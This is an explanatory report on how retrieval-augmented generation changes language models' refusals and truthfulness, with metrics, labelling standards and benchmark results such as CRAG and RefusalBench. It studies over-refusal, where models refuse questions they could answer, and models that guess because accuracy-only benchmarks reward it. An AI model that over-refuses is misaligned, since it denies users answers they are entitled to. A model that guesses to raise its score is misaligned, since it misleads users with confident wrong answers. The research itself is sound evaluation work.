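# How retrieved passages change when language models refuse to answer, and how truthful they are

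## What retrieved passages are and what counts as a refusal

A large language model can answer a factual question using only what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, the numerical weights of its network. Researchers call this closed-book answering. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages from a document collection or the web, and the system adds them to the model's input along with the question.

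With or without passages, a model can refuse to answer, typically by saying "I don't know" or that the passages do not contain the answer. Refusing is useful when the model would otherwise give a wrong answer, and unhelpful when it could have answered correctly. Passages change how often a model refuses and also which questions it refuses, though the second effect is harder to see.

### How retrieval augmentation works

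A retrieval system first turns the question into a query. In the simplest systems, the query is just the words of the question. In others, a small network converts the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A retriever then compares the query with passages indexed in advance and ranks them by how well they match. BM25, an old and still common method, scores word overlap, while vector methods score similarity of meaning. The system puts the top few passages in the prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer.

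Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, and for each question retrieved the five or ten chunks whose vectors lay closest to the question's. Their model read each chunk separately with the question, and the system then combined the results. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

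$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z),$$

where $z$ runs over the retrieved chunks, $p(z \mid x)$ is the weight the retriever gives a chunk, and $p(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability of the answer once the model has read that chunk. Lewis and colleagues trained the query encoder and the answering model together. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) describes a plainer recipe: run an off-the-shelf search over Wikipedia, join the result to the question, and leave the language model as it is. Even this significantly improved the accuracy of smaller models. Experiments on refusals mostly use the plain recipe, with all the passages in one prompt.

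Two features of retrieval matter for refusals. First, the retriever returns its five or ten highest-ranked passages even when the collection does not contain the answer. Second, a passage can match a question closely without answering it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory housed the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is relevant to this question but does not help answer it.

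In the last step, the model can still draw on what it learned in training. On Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries, the system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved chunk contained the answer. Any answer from a retrieval-augmented model may therefore come from the passages, from what the model learned in training, or from a mixture of the two that the reader cannot see.

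### What the method was meant to fix

*REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) argued for retrieval partly because a model that stores facts only in its parameters needs an ever larger network to hold more of them. A separate collection of text is easier to extend, and a person can inspect what the model read. Lewis and colleagues, also in 2020, added that closed-book models cannot easily revise what they have stored, give little insight into where an answer came from, and may produce "hallucinations". They expected retrieving text from a real source to help with all three problems.

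Lewis and colleagues' results supported their claims to a fair extent. Human judges compared 452 pairs of short factual clues written in the style of the quiz show Jeopardy. They rated the retrieval-augmented model's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the closed-book model's in 7.1%. The researchers also tested the system on 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. It named about 70% of the holders correctly with the Wikipedia copy from the matching year, but 12% or less with the copy from the other year. This is evidence, as Lewis and colleagues say, that replacing the collection updates the system. It also means that an outdated collection makes the system wrong, and they warned that probably no source, including Wikipedia, will ever be entirely factual.

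Refusals played little part in how Lewis and colleagues evaluated question answering. They counted exact matches with a reference answer, so a wrong answer and a sensible "I don't know" both scored zero.

### Right answers, wrong answers and refusals

Telling those two systems apart requires a third category. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to classify every response as correct, hallucinated or abstained, meaning a right answer, a wrong answer or a refusal. The shares of the three (accuracy, the wrong-answer rate and the refusal rate) sum to 100%. Like many researchers, they use "hallucination" for any wrong answer. The word is a little misleading here, since a model that faithfully copies a false date from a passage hasn't invented anything.

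Their ideal system answers correctly whenever the retrieved passages and what it learned in training are together enough, and otherwise refuses or asks for more information. On this view, retrieval should turn wrong answers into right ones or, failing that, into refusals. Whether a refusal is ideal depends on the standard for what the model should have been able to answer.

Some responses do not fit neatly into one of the three classes. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) define abstention as the refusal to answer a query, but treat it as a matter of degree. They place replies in which the model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess between full refusals and plain answers. How researchers classify these replies affects how many refusals they count. Some experimenters avoid the problem by constraining the output. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under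 Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) makes the model fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain". This gives clean labels but is less like an ordinary conversation.

A model may also refuse a question because it treats the answer as harmful, even when it could answer correctly. Wen and colleagues distinguish three grounds for refusing, which are the question itself (it may be ambiguous, unanswerable or lacking context), the limits of the model's knowledge, and human values, including safety. This report covers refusals for lack of knowledge or evidence, which fall under the first two grounds. They call for different remedies from safety refusals, because a better passage can supply missing evidence but gives a model no reason to answer a harmful request, such as how to make a bomb.

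Both kinds of refusal can occur in retrieval systems. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* that harmful text among the passages can trigger a safety refusal of a harmless question. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of harmless questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. However, their prompt told the models to use only the passages, so some of these refusals may have been for lack of evidence.

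### One question, four inputs

An invented example makes the cases easier to keep apart. Suppose that the Ostrey Public Library opened in 1908, and that someone asks a model in what year it opened. The model may receive any of four inputs:

- no passage at all;
- a passage stating that the library opened in 1908;
- a passage about the library's architect, her training and her taste for red sandstone, with no date in it;
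- a passage identical to the one with the right date, except that it gives the year as 1921.

A good system's response depends on whether the model reliably gives the correct date, 1908, when asked without retrieved passages. The table follows the ideal of Joren and colleagues.

| Input | Model knows the date | Model does not know the date |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | Answer 1908 | Refuse |
| Passage says 1908 | Answer 1908 | Answer 1908 |
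| Passage about the architect | Answer 1908 | Refuse |
| Passage says 1921 | Answer 1908, preferably noting the conflict | Refuse, though nothing in the input shows that it should |

The passage about the architect contains no information about the date, so the model should respond as it would without the passage. If the model can give the correct date without the passage but refuses with it, that is an over-refusal. If it can't give the correct date, it should still refuse, and any year it offers is a guess.

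The bottom right cell is the difficult case. For a model that has never learned the date, the passage that gives 1908 and the passage that gives 1921 are equally good evidence. Without other information, it has no principled way to answer in one case and refuse in the other. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible, definite answer, whether or not that answer is true. They left truth out of the definition because a working system has no answer key. Both passages are therefore sufficient, and a check for sufficiency will accept the wrong date, 1921. To catch the error, a system needs information from outside the passage, such as the model's own memory or a second source.

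Setiawan's scoring differs from the column for the model that knows the date. Setiawan instructs models to answer only from the passages, so even a model that knows the date should refuse when given the architect passage or the passage that says 1921. A model that reads 1921 and answers 1908 fails, because the benchmark tests whether the model detects an unreliable passage and gives no credit for answering correctly despite it. This standard has some merit where every answer must rest on a document that a reader can check, as in a law office, but penalising the right year seems perverse for a general assistant. Because the same response can succeed under one standard and fail under the other, a refusal figure means little without the instructions the model was given.

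### Why the total refusal rate misleads

The best-known finding is that passages make models refuse less. In tests by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. GPT-4o went from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 18.6%. All three models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may well differ today. Accuracy rose overall, so some of the drop in refusals was an improvement. Gemini's rate could only fall from 100%, and a model that refuses every question is presumably refusing many it could answer. Joren and colleagues nonetheless conclude that passages weakened the models' ability to refuse when they should, and suggest that the mere presence of text may raise a model's confidence.

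How often a model declines to answer varies with what the passage contains. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, multiple-choice questions about which disease a given drug treats or should not be used for, with "not enough information" among the options. When the passage named the disease, the model declined 24.5% of the questions and got only 3.8% wrong. When the passage named only the broad family of diseases, it declined 55.3% and got 18.1% wrong. When the passage discussed the drug but mentioned neither, it declined 83.8% and got 2.5% wrong. Each group contains different questions, so the figures don't show how answers to the same question change with the passage. Still, the high error rate when the passage names only the family is worrying. Such a passage is like one saying that the Ostrey library opened "before the First World War",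 which is true and relevant but apparently can lead the model to pick a year.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* Their version of Qwen-2.5-7B refused 2.7% of questions with no passages and 36.3% with ten irrelevant ones. Among the questions they judged it able to answer from its own knowledge, refusals rose from none to 35.5%. Replacing one of the ten irrelevant passages with a supportive one reduced refusals to zero. The architect passage has the same harmful effect when it makes a model that knows the date refuse to answer.

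Retrieved passages can turn a refusal into a right answer, a correct refusal into a wrong answer, or a right answer into a refusal. All three changes can happen in the same system, and they partly cancel out in the total. Large models make these errors too. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro et al., 2025) tested more than 30 models, including frontier systems, and found both over-confidence and over-caution, with refusal accuracy below 50% on multi-document tasks.

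The same drop in refusals can accompany better or worse answers. Suppose a model, closed-book, answers 45 of 100 questions correctly and 15 wrongly, and refuses 40. With passages, it refuses 30. If the ten extra answers are all right, the model now has 55 right and 15 wrong. If they are all wrong, it has 45 right and 25 wrong. The refusal rate is 30% in both cases, so telling whether the passages helped or did damage requires counting the wrong answers too.

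In a worse case, suppose that 25 refusals became right answers, but 15 questions that the model used to answer correctly became refusals. The totals are again 55 right, 15 wrong and 30 refused, as in the harmless case, but the model now refuses 15 questions that it answered correctly without passages. The two cases can't be told apart from totals, so one has to compare the result for each question in the closed-book run with its result in the run with passages.

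## How to tell a correct refusal from an incorrect one

To judge whether a change in a model's refusals is an improvement, an experimenter needs to know which questions the model should have answered. Researchers decide this in four ways. Some look at what the model knows without passages, some at what the passages contain, and some at both. Others build test cases in which refusing is correct by design. These methods often disagree about whether the same response is correct.

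### The model's own knowledge

Under what might be called the memory standard, a model should answer the questions it can answer closed-book and refuse the rest. A single closed-book answer is poor evidence that the model knows something, because models normally choose words partly at random and may give the right date once and a wrong one the next time. Experimenters therefore ask the model the same question many times.

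Zhou and colleagues sample 16 answers from the model to each question, plus one with the randomness switched off. They use these answers to sort the questions into four classes: highly known, maybe known, weakly known and unknown. The model should answer the highly known and maybe known questions and refuse the others. They chose this cutoff after checking how often the model's answers were right in each class.

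A more lenient rule comes from Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, who draw 256 answers to each training question and treat it as beyond the model's knowledge only if all 256 are wrong. How lenient this is depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has probability $p$ of being right, the chance of at least one right answer in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose a model doesn't know when the Ostrey library opened and picks a year at random from a century, so that $p = 0.01$. It has a 15% chance of picking 1908 at least once in 16 attempts, and a 92% chance in 256. With 256 attempts, the rule would very probably count a model that is only guessing as knowing the date. This matters little for Wei and colleagues, who wanted to find questions the model almost certainly can't answer and use them in training. But using the rule to judge refusals would mark many sensible ones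 as incorrect.

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, avoid the problem by counting a question as known if the share of right answers among the samples exceeds a threshold. They admit that a differently worded prompt might draw out different knowledge, so the boundary between known and unknown questions is somewhat blurred whatever the threshold.

Labels of this sort apply to only one model. Sun and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B knew about 29% of the questions in their test set from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, while the larger Llama-2-13B knew about 51%. An experimenter who uses the smaller model's labels to score the larger one will count some refusals as correct when the larger model could have answered the question.

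### What the passages contain

Under the passage standard, a model should answer if the passages contain enough information and refuse if they don't, regardless of what the model remembers. Joren and colleagues give the most careful definition of "enough", which they call sufficient context. Passages meet it if they support a plausible answer, even a false one. An answer is plausible if it is the right kind of answer for the question, such as a location for a question about a birthplace.

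Multi-hop questions require combining several facts. The context is sufficient for such a question if it contains all the facts and the links between them. In Joren and colleagues' example, a context that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York is not enough to tell where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

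Ambiguity makes sufficiency harder to judge. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille does. An ambiguous question has sufficient context only if the context both resolves the ambiguity and supplies the answer. Joren and colleagues' own example does not fit this rule well. They ask what sport Mia plays and give a context in which one Mia plays basketball and another plays volleyball. They call it sufficient because it gives an answer for either Mia, although nothing shows which one the question is about. Another careful reader could well label it insufficient. Contradictory information also makes a context insufficient, as when a page dates the library to 1908 in one line and 1921 in another.

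Joren and colleagues use a language model as an automatic rater to apply the definition to large datasets. They tested several candidates on 115 pairs of questions and contexts that people had labelled, and added closely related text that did not answer the question to make the set difficult. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human label in 93% of cases, and in 87% without the example. Two methods that need an answer key scored lower. Searching the context for the reference answer scored 81%, and a model trained to test whether a text supports a given answer scored 83%.

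The rater's result is good, but with only 115 cases, its eight errors are compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 87% to 96%. Joren and colleagues also used a smaller and cheaper rater, FLAMe, which reached 88%. FLAMe processes long contexts in chunks and labels the whole context sufficient if any one chunk is. It therefore seems likely to mislabel a sufficient context as insufficient when the facts needed for a multi-hop question lie in different chunks.

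Joren and colleagues use "sufficient context" to describe the input, and they do not propose that models refuse whenever it is missing. In their tests, models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context. They believe this is mostly because the models had already learned the answers in training. Under the passage standard, all of those correct answers would count as failures to refuse.

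### Memory and passages together

Sun and colleagues combine the two sources. Let $KB_{\text{param}}$ be the set of questions the model can answer closed-book, and $KB_r$ the set for which at least one retrieved passage contains the right answer. The questions the whole system should answer are then

$$KB_{\text{rag}} = KB_{\text{param}} \cup KB_r,$$

and it should refuse only those outside both sets. This gives four groups of questions, depending on whether memory, the passages, both or neither can supply the answer. To sort them, Sun and colleagues sample closed-book answers and have GPT-4o judge whether the passages contain or directly imply the right answer. That check differs from sufficient context, because it requires the answer to be true.

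The library example shows where the three standards part company. The passage column uses sufficient context, and the combined column follows Sun and colleagues.

| Model and input | Memory standard | Passage standard | Combined standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the date, no passage | Answer | Refuse | Answer |
| Knows the date, passage gives 1908 | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Knows the date, architect passage | Answer | Refuse | Answer |
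| Knows the date, passage gives 1921 | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Does not know, no passage | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Does not know, passage gives 1908 | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
| Does not know, architect passage | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Does not know, passage gives 1921 | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |

Two standards can both require the model to answer but differ on which answer is correct. A model given the passage that gives 1921 may answer 1921 under the passage standard, but should answer 1908 under the other two if it knows the correct date.

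These disagreements affect a large share of real questions. Sun and colleagues retrieved three Wikipedia passages for each question and published the size of all four groups. Their counts imply that Llama-2-7B should refuse 93% of the questions in Natural Questions under the memory standard, 35% if only the passages matter, and 34% under the combined standard. On TriviaQA the figures are 71%, 42% and 32%. The memory standard is unsuitable for a system with retrieval, since under it the model should refuse thousands of questions that the passages answer. Ignoring memory makes little difference on Natural Questions, because this small model knew few of the answers, but on TriviaQA it means the model should refuse 1,109 questions whose answers it knew.

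The combined standard is the best default for a general assistant, but it doesn't account for questions that need one fact from memory and one from a passage. Suppose a model is asked when the Ostrey library opened. A passage says it opened in the same year as the town's tramway, and the model's memory includes the tramway's opening year, 1908, but not the library's. Neither the model's memory nor the passage contains the answer on its own, so Sun and colleagues' procedure would probably put the question in the group to refuse. Under Joren and colleagues' ideal, which counts whatever passages and memory can supply in combination, the model should answer. Joren and colleagues found real cases like this among the correct answers that models gave with insufficient context.

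When neither source supplies the answer, Sun and colleagues prefer "I don't know" even to a correct guess, arguing that rewarding unsupported answers may encourage speculation. That is reasonable in training, though a user who receives a correct answer has no reason to object.

### Test cases built so that refusal is right

An experimenter can construct the question and passages so that it is known in advance whether a model should refuse. RefusalBench, by Muhamed and colleagues, does this by adding flaws to questions that models can already answer. For the version based on Natural Questions, they chose 100 questions that all their frontier models answered correctly from an intact passage. A language model then altered the question or the passage according to one of 176 recipes.

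The recipes produce six kinds of defect. Applied to the library, they might give a text about two different Ostrey libraries (ambiguity), a text with two opening dates (contradiction), a text with the date removed (missing information), or a question about a wing the library never had (false premise). A question about average yearly attendance when the text covers only two days would be a mismatch of detail, and a question about whether the reading room is beautiful would ask for an opinion that facts can't settle. Each defect comes in three strengths. A competent model can work around the mildest and should answer, but it should refuse at the other two. Without the mild cases, a model could score perfectly by refusing everything.

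The altered cases were hard to check. Several models wrote versions of each case, and all of them then checked every version. On the Natural Questions cases, models passed 91.0% of their own work and 82.1% of other models' work. Agreement between checkers fell as low as 0.061, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Muhamed and colleagues therefore kept only the cases that every checker approved. A human expert then examined 180 cases from each of the two final sets and passed 93.1% of the single-document cases and 88.3% of the multi-document ones. So roughly one multi-document case in nine may have a fault, and even a perfect model might not score 100%.

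On RefusalBench, the highest refusal accuracy was 73.0% on the 1,600 single-document cases, by Claude Sonnet 4, and 47.4% on the 1,506 multi-document cases, by DeepSeek-R1. These figures understate how often the models refused when they should have, because a refusal counted only if the model also named the right defect. On the single-document cases, for example, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it named the right defect just 54.1% of the time. It also refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered.

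*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) presents UAEval4RAG, a program that writes new requests for any collection of documents without changing the documents. It generates six types of request: underspecified, nonsensical, based on a false assumption, unsafe, requiring a format the system can't handle (such as a photograph), and out-of-database. The out-of-database requests are the most relevant to missing evidence. To produce them, the program extracts key phrases from the collection, finds recent news on the same subjects, and writes a question from a news article. It then searches the collection and keeps the question only if none of the retrieved chunks answers it. Three of the researchers checked 100 generated requests for each of two collections, covering all six types, and judged that 92% fit their category.

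Peng and colleagues also accept responses other than refusals. Their "acceptable ratio" is the share of responses that suit the type of request. If a request is underspecified, the system can refuse, ask for clarification or give a balanced reply covering several readings. If the user asks for a photograph, the only acceptable response is to say that the system can't supply one. They combine this ratio with the correctness of ordinary answers in a joint score, weighting correctness at 0.7 and the acceptable ratio at 0.3, and advise users to choose their own weights. In their tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 10.4% on the acceptable ratio but by only 0.4% on correctness, so a benchmark of only answerable questions would have shown hardly any difference between the two.

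*Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (2025) extends the approach to 3,048 multi-hop questions. It reuses Peng and colleagues' measures and adds GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to the systems tested. Llama 3.3-70B both wrote and verified the questions, which is a weakness because models readily passed their own work in RefusalBench.

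Tests that set the correct response by design are easy to repeat and don't require sampling each model's knowledge. However, they usually in effect apply the passage standard, so a model that reads two conflicting dates and gives the right one from memory will fail a contradiction case in RefusalBench. Newer models can likewise fail out-of-database questions by correctly answering them from news they learned in training. Muhamed and colleagues also concede that artificial defects may not reflect how messy real documents are.

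### Counting refusals against the labels

Once every question has a label, each response falls into one of six cells, which Zhou and colleagues set out as follows.

| | Right answer | Refusal | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model should answer | A | B | C |
| Model should refuse | D | E | F |

B contains the over-refusals and E the correct refusals. D looks odd, since it holds right answers to questions the model supposedly couldn't answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute it, along with C, to the threshold used in sampling and to the model's sensitivity to the prompt. The usual measures are

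$$\text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{B}{A+B+C}, \qquad \text{refusal recall} = \frac{E}{D+E+F},$$

$$\text{refusal precision} = \frac{E}{B+E}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Recall is the share of questions the model refused out of all those it should have refused. Precision is the share of its refusals that were correct. $F_1$ combines the two and is high only when both are high.

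In an invented set of 100 questions, a model should answer 60 and refuse 40. System one refuses 12 of the questions it should answer and 22 of those it should refuse. System two refuses 26 of the questions it should answer and 8 of those it should refuse. Each system refuses 34 questions in total. The table also includes two crude systems for comparison, one that refuses 34 questions at random and one that refuses all 100.

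| | System one | System two | Random 34 (expected) | Refuses all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal rate | 20% | 43% | 34% | 100% |
| Refusal recall | 55% | 20% | 34% | 100% |
| Refusal precision | 65% | 24% | 40% | 40% |
| $F_1$ | 59% | 22% | 37% | 57% |

System two does worse than chance, but you can't tell this from its refusal rate of 34%. The last column shows a problem with $F_1$. A system that refuses everything is useless, yet it scores 57%, nearly as much as system one, because $F_1$ doesn't count the questions that a model rightly chose to answer. Anyone who reports $F_1$ should also report the over-refusal rate.

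Published figures can also be hard to compare, because the same name can refer to different formulas. The recall formula above matches Sun and colleagues' definition. Zhou and colleagues call this fraction the "proper refusal rate", but they appear to calculate the refusal recall in their results differently. For Qwen-2.5-7B with ten irrelevant passages, they report a recall of 25.7%, while their other figures imply that the model refused about 37% of the questions it should have refused. The 25.7% figure fits a formula that divides correct refusals by correct refusals plus all wrong answers, $E/(C+E+F)$. Under that formula, refusal recall falls when the model wrongly answers a question it should have answered, but not when it correctly answers one it should have refused.

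### Where the labels go wrong

All these measures depend on sorting the responses correctly, which is difficult when a reply is hedged. Suppose the reference answer is 1908 and the model replies, "I don't know for certain, but it may have been 1908". A program that searches for the reference answer will count this as correct, while one that searches for refusal phrases will count it as a refusal. Searching for the reference answer will also count "It opened in 1921, not 1908" as correct, although that reply rejects the right date. Sun and colleagues judge correctness with such a search, and cite earlier work in which it agreed with human judgement about 90% of the time. Zhou and colleagues combine a language-model judge, an exact match and a filter for refusal phrases, which should catch more of the awkward cases.

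People also find these replies hard to classify. When three members of Peng and colleagues' team sorted 150 responses into answers, refusals and requests for clarification, their agreement was only 0.76. It was 0.83 when they judged whether a response was acceptable. Three language models matched the team's acceptability labels 81% to 84% of the time. Errors at that rate can hide a small difference between two systems.

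Wei and colleagues had three models judge the same responses on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark. They conclude that the comparison is robust, which is true for large gaps, such as their own system's clear lead under every judge, but not for small ones. Scored by accuracy minus the wrong-answer rate, a plain prompted model beat a conventionally fine-tuned one under one judge (5.3 to 1.4) but lost to it under another (6.5 to 6.7).

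A response may also be marked wrong because of a flaw in the answer key. Joren and colleagues found responses marked wrong where the passage gave an answer that conflicted with the key. Sometimes two people share the name in the question, and the key describes one while the passage describes the other. The same problem could affect Sun and colleagues' procedure. If a passage gives a correct answer that differs from the key, GPT-4o should report that the right answer is missing, and the question may be labelled as one to refuse. A model that answers correctly from the passage would then be penalized both for answering and for giving a wrong answer.

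Even a good automatic rater adds noticeable noise to the scores. Suppose a rater with 93% accuracy labels the 100 invented questions, making errors at the same rate in both groups. A system that refuses exactly the right 40 questions would then score about 90% on recall and about 5% on over-refusal. Differences of a few points near the top of the scale therefore mean little until someone has checked a sample of the labels by hand.

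The most misleading error is to keep closed-book labels after adding a helpful passage. The passage may enable the model to answer a question it should refuse from memory, but the old label counts a correct answer as a failure to refuse. Zhou and colleagues kept the old labels so that their settings would stay comparable, and they warn readers to treat the resulting refusal scores with caution. With one supportive passage among ten, the ordinary Qwen-2.5-7B answered 86.3% of the questions correctly, yet its refusal recall was zero because it refused nothing. A version fine-tuned to refuse had the best refusal $F_1$ in that setting, at 57%, but it refused 23% of the questions, and its overall score, which also credits correct refusals, was lower, at 78.7%. An experimenter who compared only refusal scores would pick the worse system. Relabelling the questions with the passages included avoids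 this error, but it requires a new label for every combination of model, question and passages.

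## How to measure what retrieval does to refusals and truthfulness

An experimenter can measure much of what retrieval does without deciding which questions the model should have answered. They can ask the same questions with and without passages, sort the responses into right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and assign a value to each outcome. The three rates and these values are enough to tell whether the passages made the responses better overall, which is mostly what someone choosing a system wants to know. Judging an individual refusal still requires a label for whether the model should have answered that question.

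### Running the comparison

To measure the effect of retrieval, the experimenter runs the model twice on the same questions, both times with a refusal instruction such as "If you don't know the answer, say 'I don't know'". Only the second run includes the retrieved passages. Both runs use the same model version, sampling settings and grader, and the experimenter records the outcome for every question as well as the totals.

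The refusal instruction is the easiest part to get wrong. Prompts for retrieval systems often tell the model to answer only from the passages. That instruction makes no sense in a closed-book run, which has no passages, so an experimenter has to drop it there. The difference between the runs then combines the effect of the passages with the effect of a stricter instruction. It is better to use the same wording in both runs, chosen to make sense with or without passages. If the finished product will use the stricter wording, a third run with the passages and that wording will show how much the wording adds.

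Some responses will change between runs by chance, and a second closed-book run shows how many. Suppose the model answers 30 questions correctly in the first run and gets three of them wrong in the second. If it also gets three of them wrong when given passages, that is no evidence that the passages misled it.

The test questions should include some whose answers the retriever fails to find, in roughly the proportion users will encounter. If every question comes with a passage that answers it, most answers that replace refusals will be correct, and retrieval will look safer than it is.

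### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Many benchmarks report only accuracy, which rewards guessing over refusing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right if it answers that the Ostrey library opened in 1908. Answering scores an average of 0.1 points, while refusing scores zero. Answering would still score higher on average if the chance were only 1%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that refusing is never the best response when a right answer scores one and everything else scores zero. This scoring is very common. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave refusals no credit and the tenth gave partial credit. They argue that developers who optimise models for such tests may end up with models that guess.

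Kalai and colleagues point out that retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, since guessing still scores better than refusing whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. A comparison based on accuracy can therefore favour passages that merely made the model guess more often. If passages turn 40 refusals out of 100 questions into 4 right answers and 36 wrong ones, accuracy rises by four points.

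This also happens with real models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which refuses often and makes far fewer errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They also tested a simple remedy on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, having the model answer each question twice and refuse if its answers disagreed. Accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. Their other scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%.

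### The truthfulness score and the break-even rule

The usual fix is to subtract the wrong-answer rate from accuracy. The resulting truthfulness score counts a right answer as 1, a refusal as 0 and a wrong answer as −1. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used this score for its benchmark of retrieval systems, and when people did the grading, useful answers with minor errors earned half a point. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses the same one-point penalty under the name "net score".

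Nothing makes −1 the right value for every use. Wei and colleagues treat the weights as adjustable and leave the value of a refusal to whoever deploys the system. If $A$, $R$ and $W$ are the shares of right answers, refusals and wrong answers, a right answer earns 1, a refusal earns $w$ and a wrong answer costs $c$, then the score is

$$S = A + wR - cW.$$

These values determine when a model should answer. If its answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - (1-p)c$ on average, and refusing earns $w$. Answering is better when

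$$p - (1-p)c > w, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{w+c}{1+c}.$$

The fraction on the right is the break-even chance, $t$.

| Value of a refusal, $w$ | Cost of a wrong answer, $c$ | Break-even chance, $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (accuracy alone) | 0% |
| −0.5 | 1 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 (the usual truthfulness score) | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% |
| 0 | 3 | 75% |
| 0 | 9 | 90% |

(The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. Their own formula gives 3, which is the figure in the 2026 article.)

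Two rows of the table have the same break-even chance, 75%, and they also rank any set of systems in the same order. Since the three shares sum to one, the score can be rewritten as

$$S = w + (1+c)\,[(1-t)A - tW],$$

so only $t$ affects the ranking. An experimenter therefore has one number to choose. It also gives a quick test of retrieval. When passages reduce refusals, they improve the score only if the gain in accuracy makes up more than a share $t$ of the fall in refusals.

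Choosing $t$ means judging how much more harm a wrong answer does than a refusal. A wrong opening date matters less in a pub quiz than on a bronze plaque. Accuracy alone is a fair measure where a wrong answer does no more harm than a refusal, for instance when the user will check every suggestion. Kalai and colleagues accept that the harm varies with the setting, and contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Publishing all three rates is therefore sensible, because readers can then weigh them for their own setting.

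In 2026, Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the scoring rule in the prompt so that the model can adjust how often it refuses. With a penalty of 1, telling GPT-5 the rule raised its score on SimpleQA from 0.05 to 0.18. But they acknowledge that ordinary users rarely say how sure they want the model to be. An experimenter who wants to know how a product behaves in normal use should leave the rule out of both runs.

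Any score should also be compared with $w$, the score of a system that refuses everything. This is a low baseline, but frontier models have scored below it. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with penalties of 3 and 9 stated in the prompt, and all four scored below zero.

### What happened on CRAG in 2024

Yang and colleagues provide the best-documented case of retrieval raising accuracy while lowering truthfulness. Their benchmark, CRAG, has 4,409 questions on finance, sport, music, film and general topics. Some have false premises, and some have answers that change by the second, such as a share price. The basic comparison used 1,335 of these questions, with prompts that encouraged the model to answer "I don't know" when its confidence was low. In the web condition, the model also received text from up to five pages returned by a search engine. A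 fuller condition used 50 pages and a database of facts. The figures are percentages, except for truthfulness, which is in points.

| Model and input | Refused | Right | Wrong | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, closed-book | 53.0 | 33.5 | 13.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, web pages | 35.9 | 35.9 | 28.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, more pages and database | 26.3 | 43.6 | 30.1 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, closed-book | 38.8 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 3.4 |
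| Llama 3 70B, web pages | 33.3 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, more pages and database | 27.8 | 40.6 | 31.6 | 9.1 |

GPT-4 Turbo's refusal rate fell by 17.1 percentage points when it was given web pages, but its accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. The gain in accuracy was 14% of the fall in refusals. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, that share must exceed 50% for retrieval to improve the score. Here, retrieval would have improved the score only if a wrong answer lost less than about a sixth of the points a right one gained. The model's selective accuracy, the share of its attempted answers that were right, fell from 71% to 56%.

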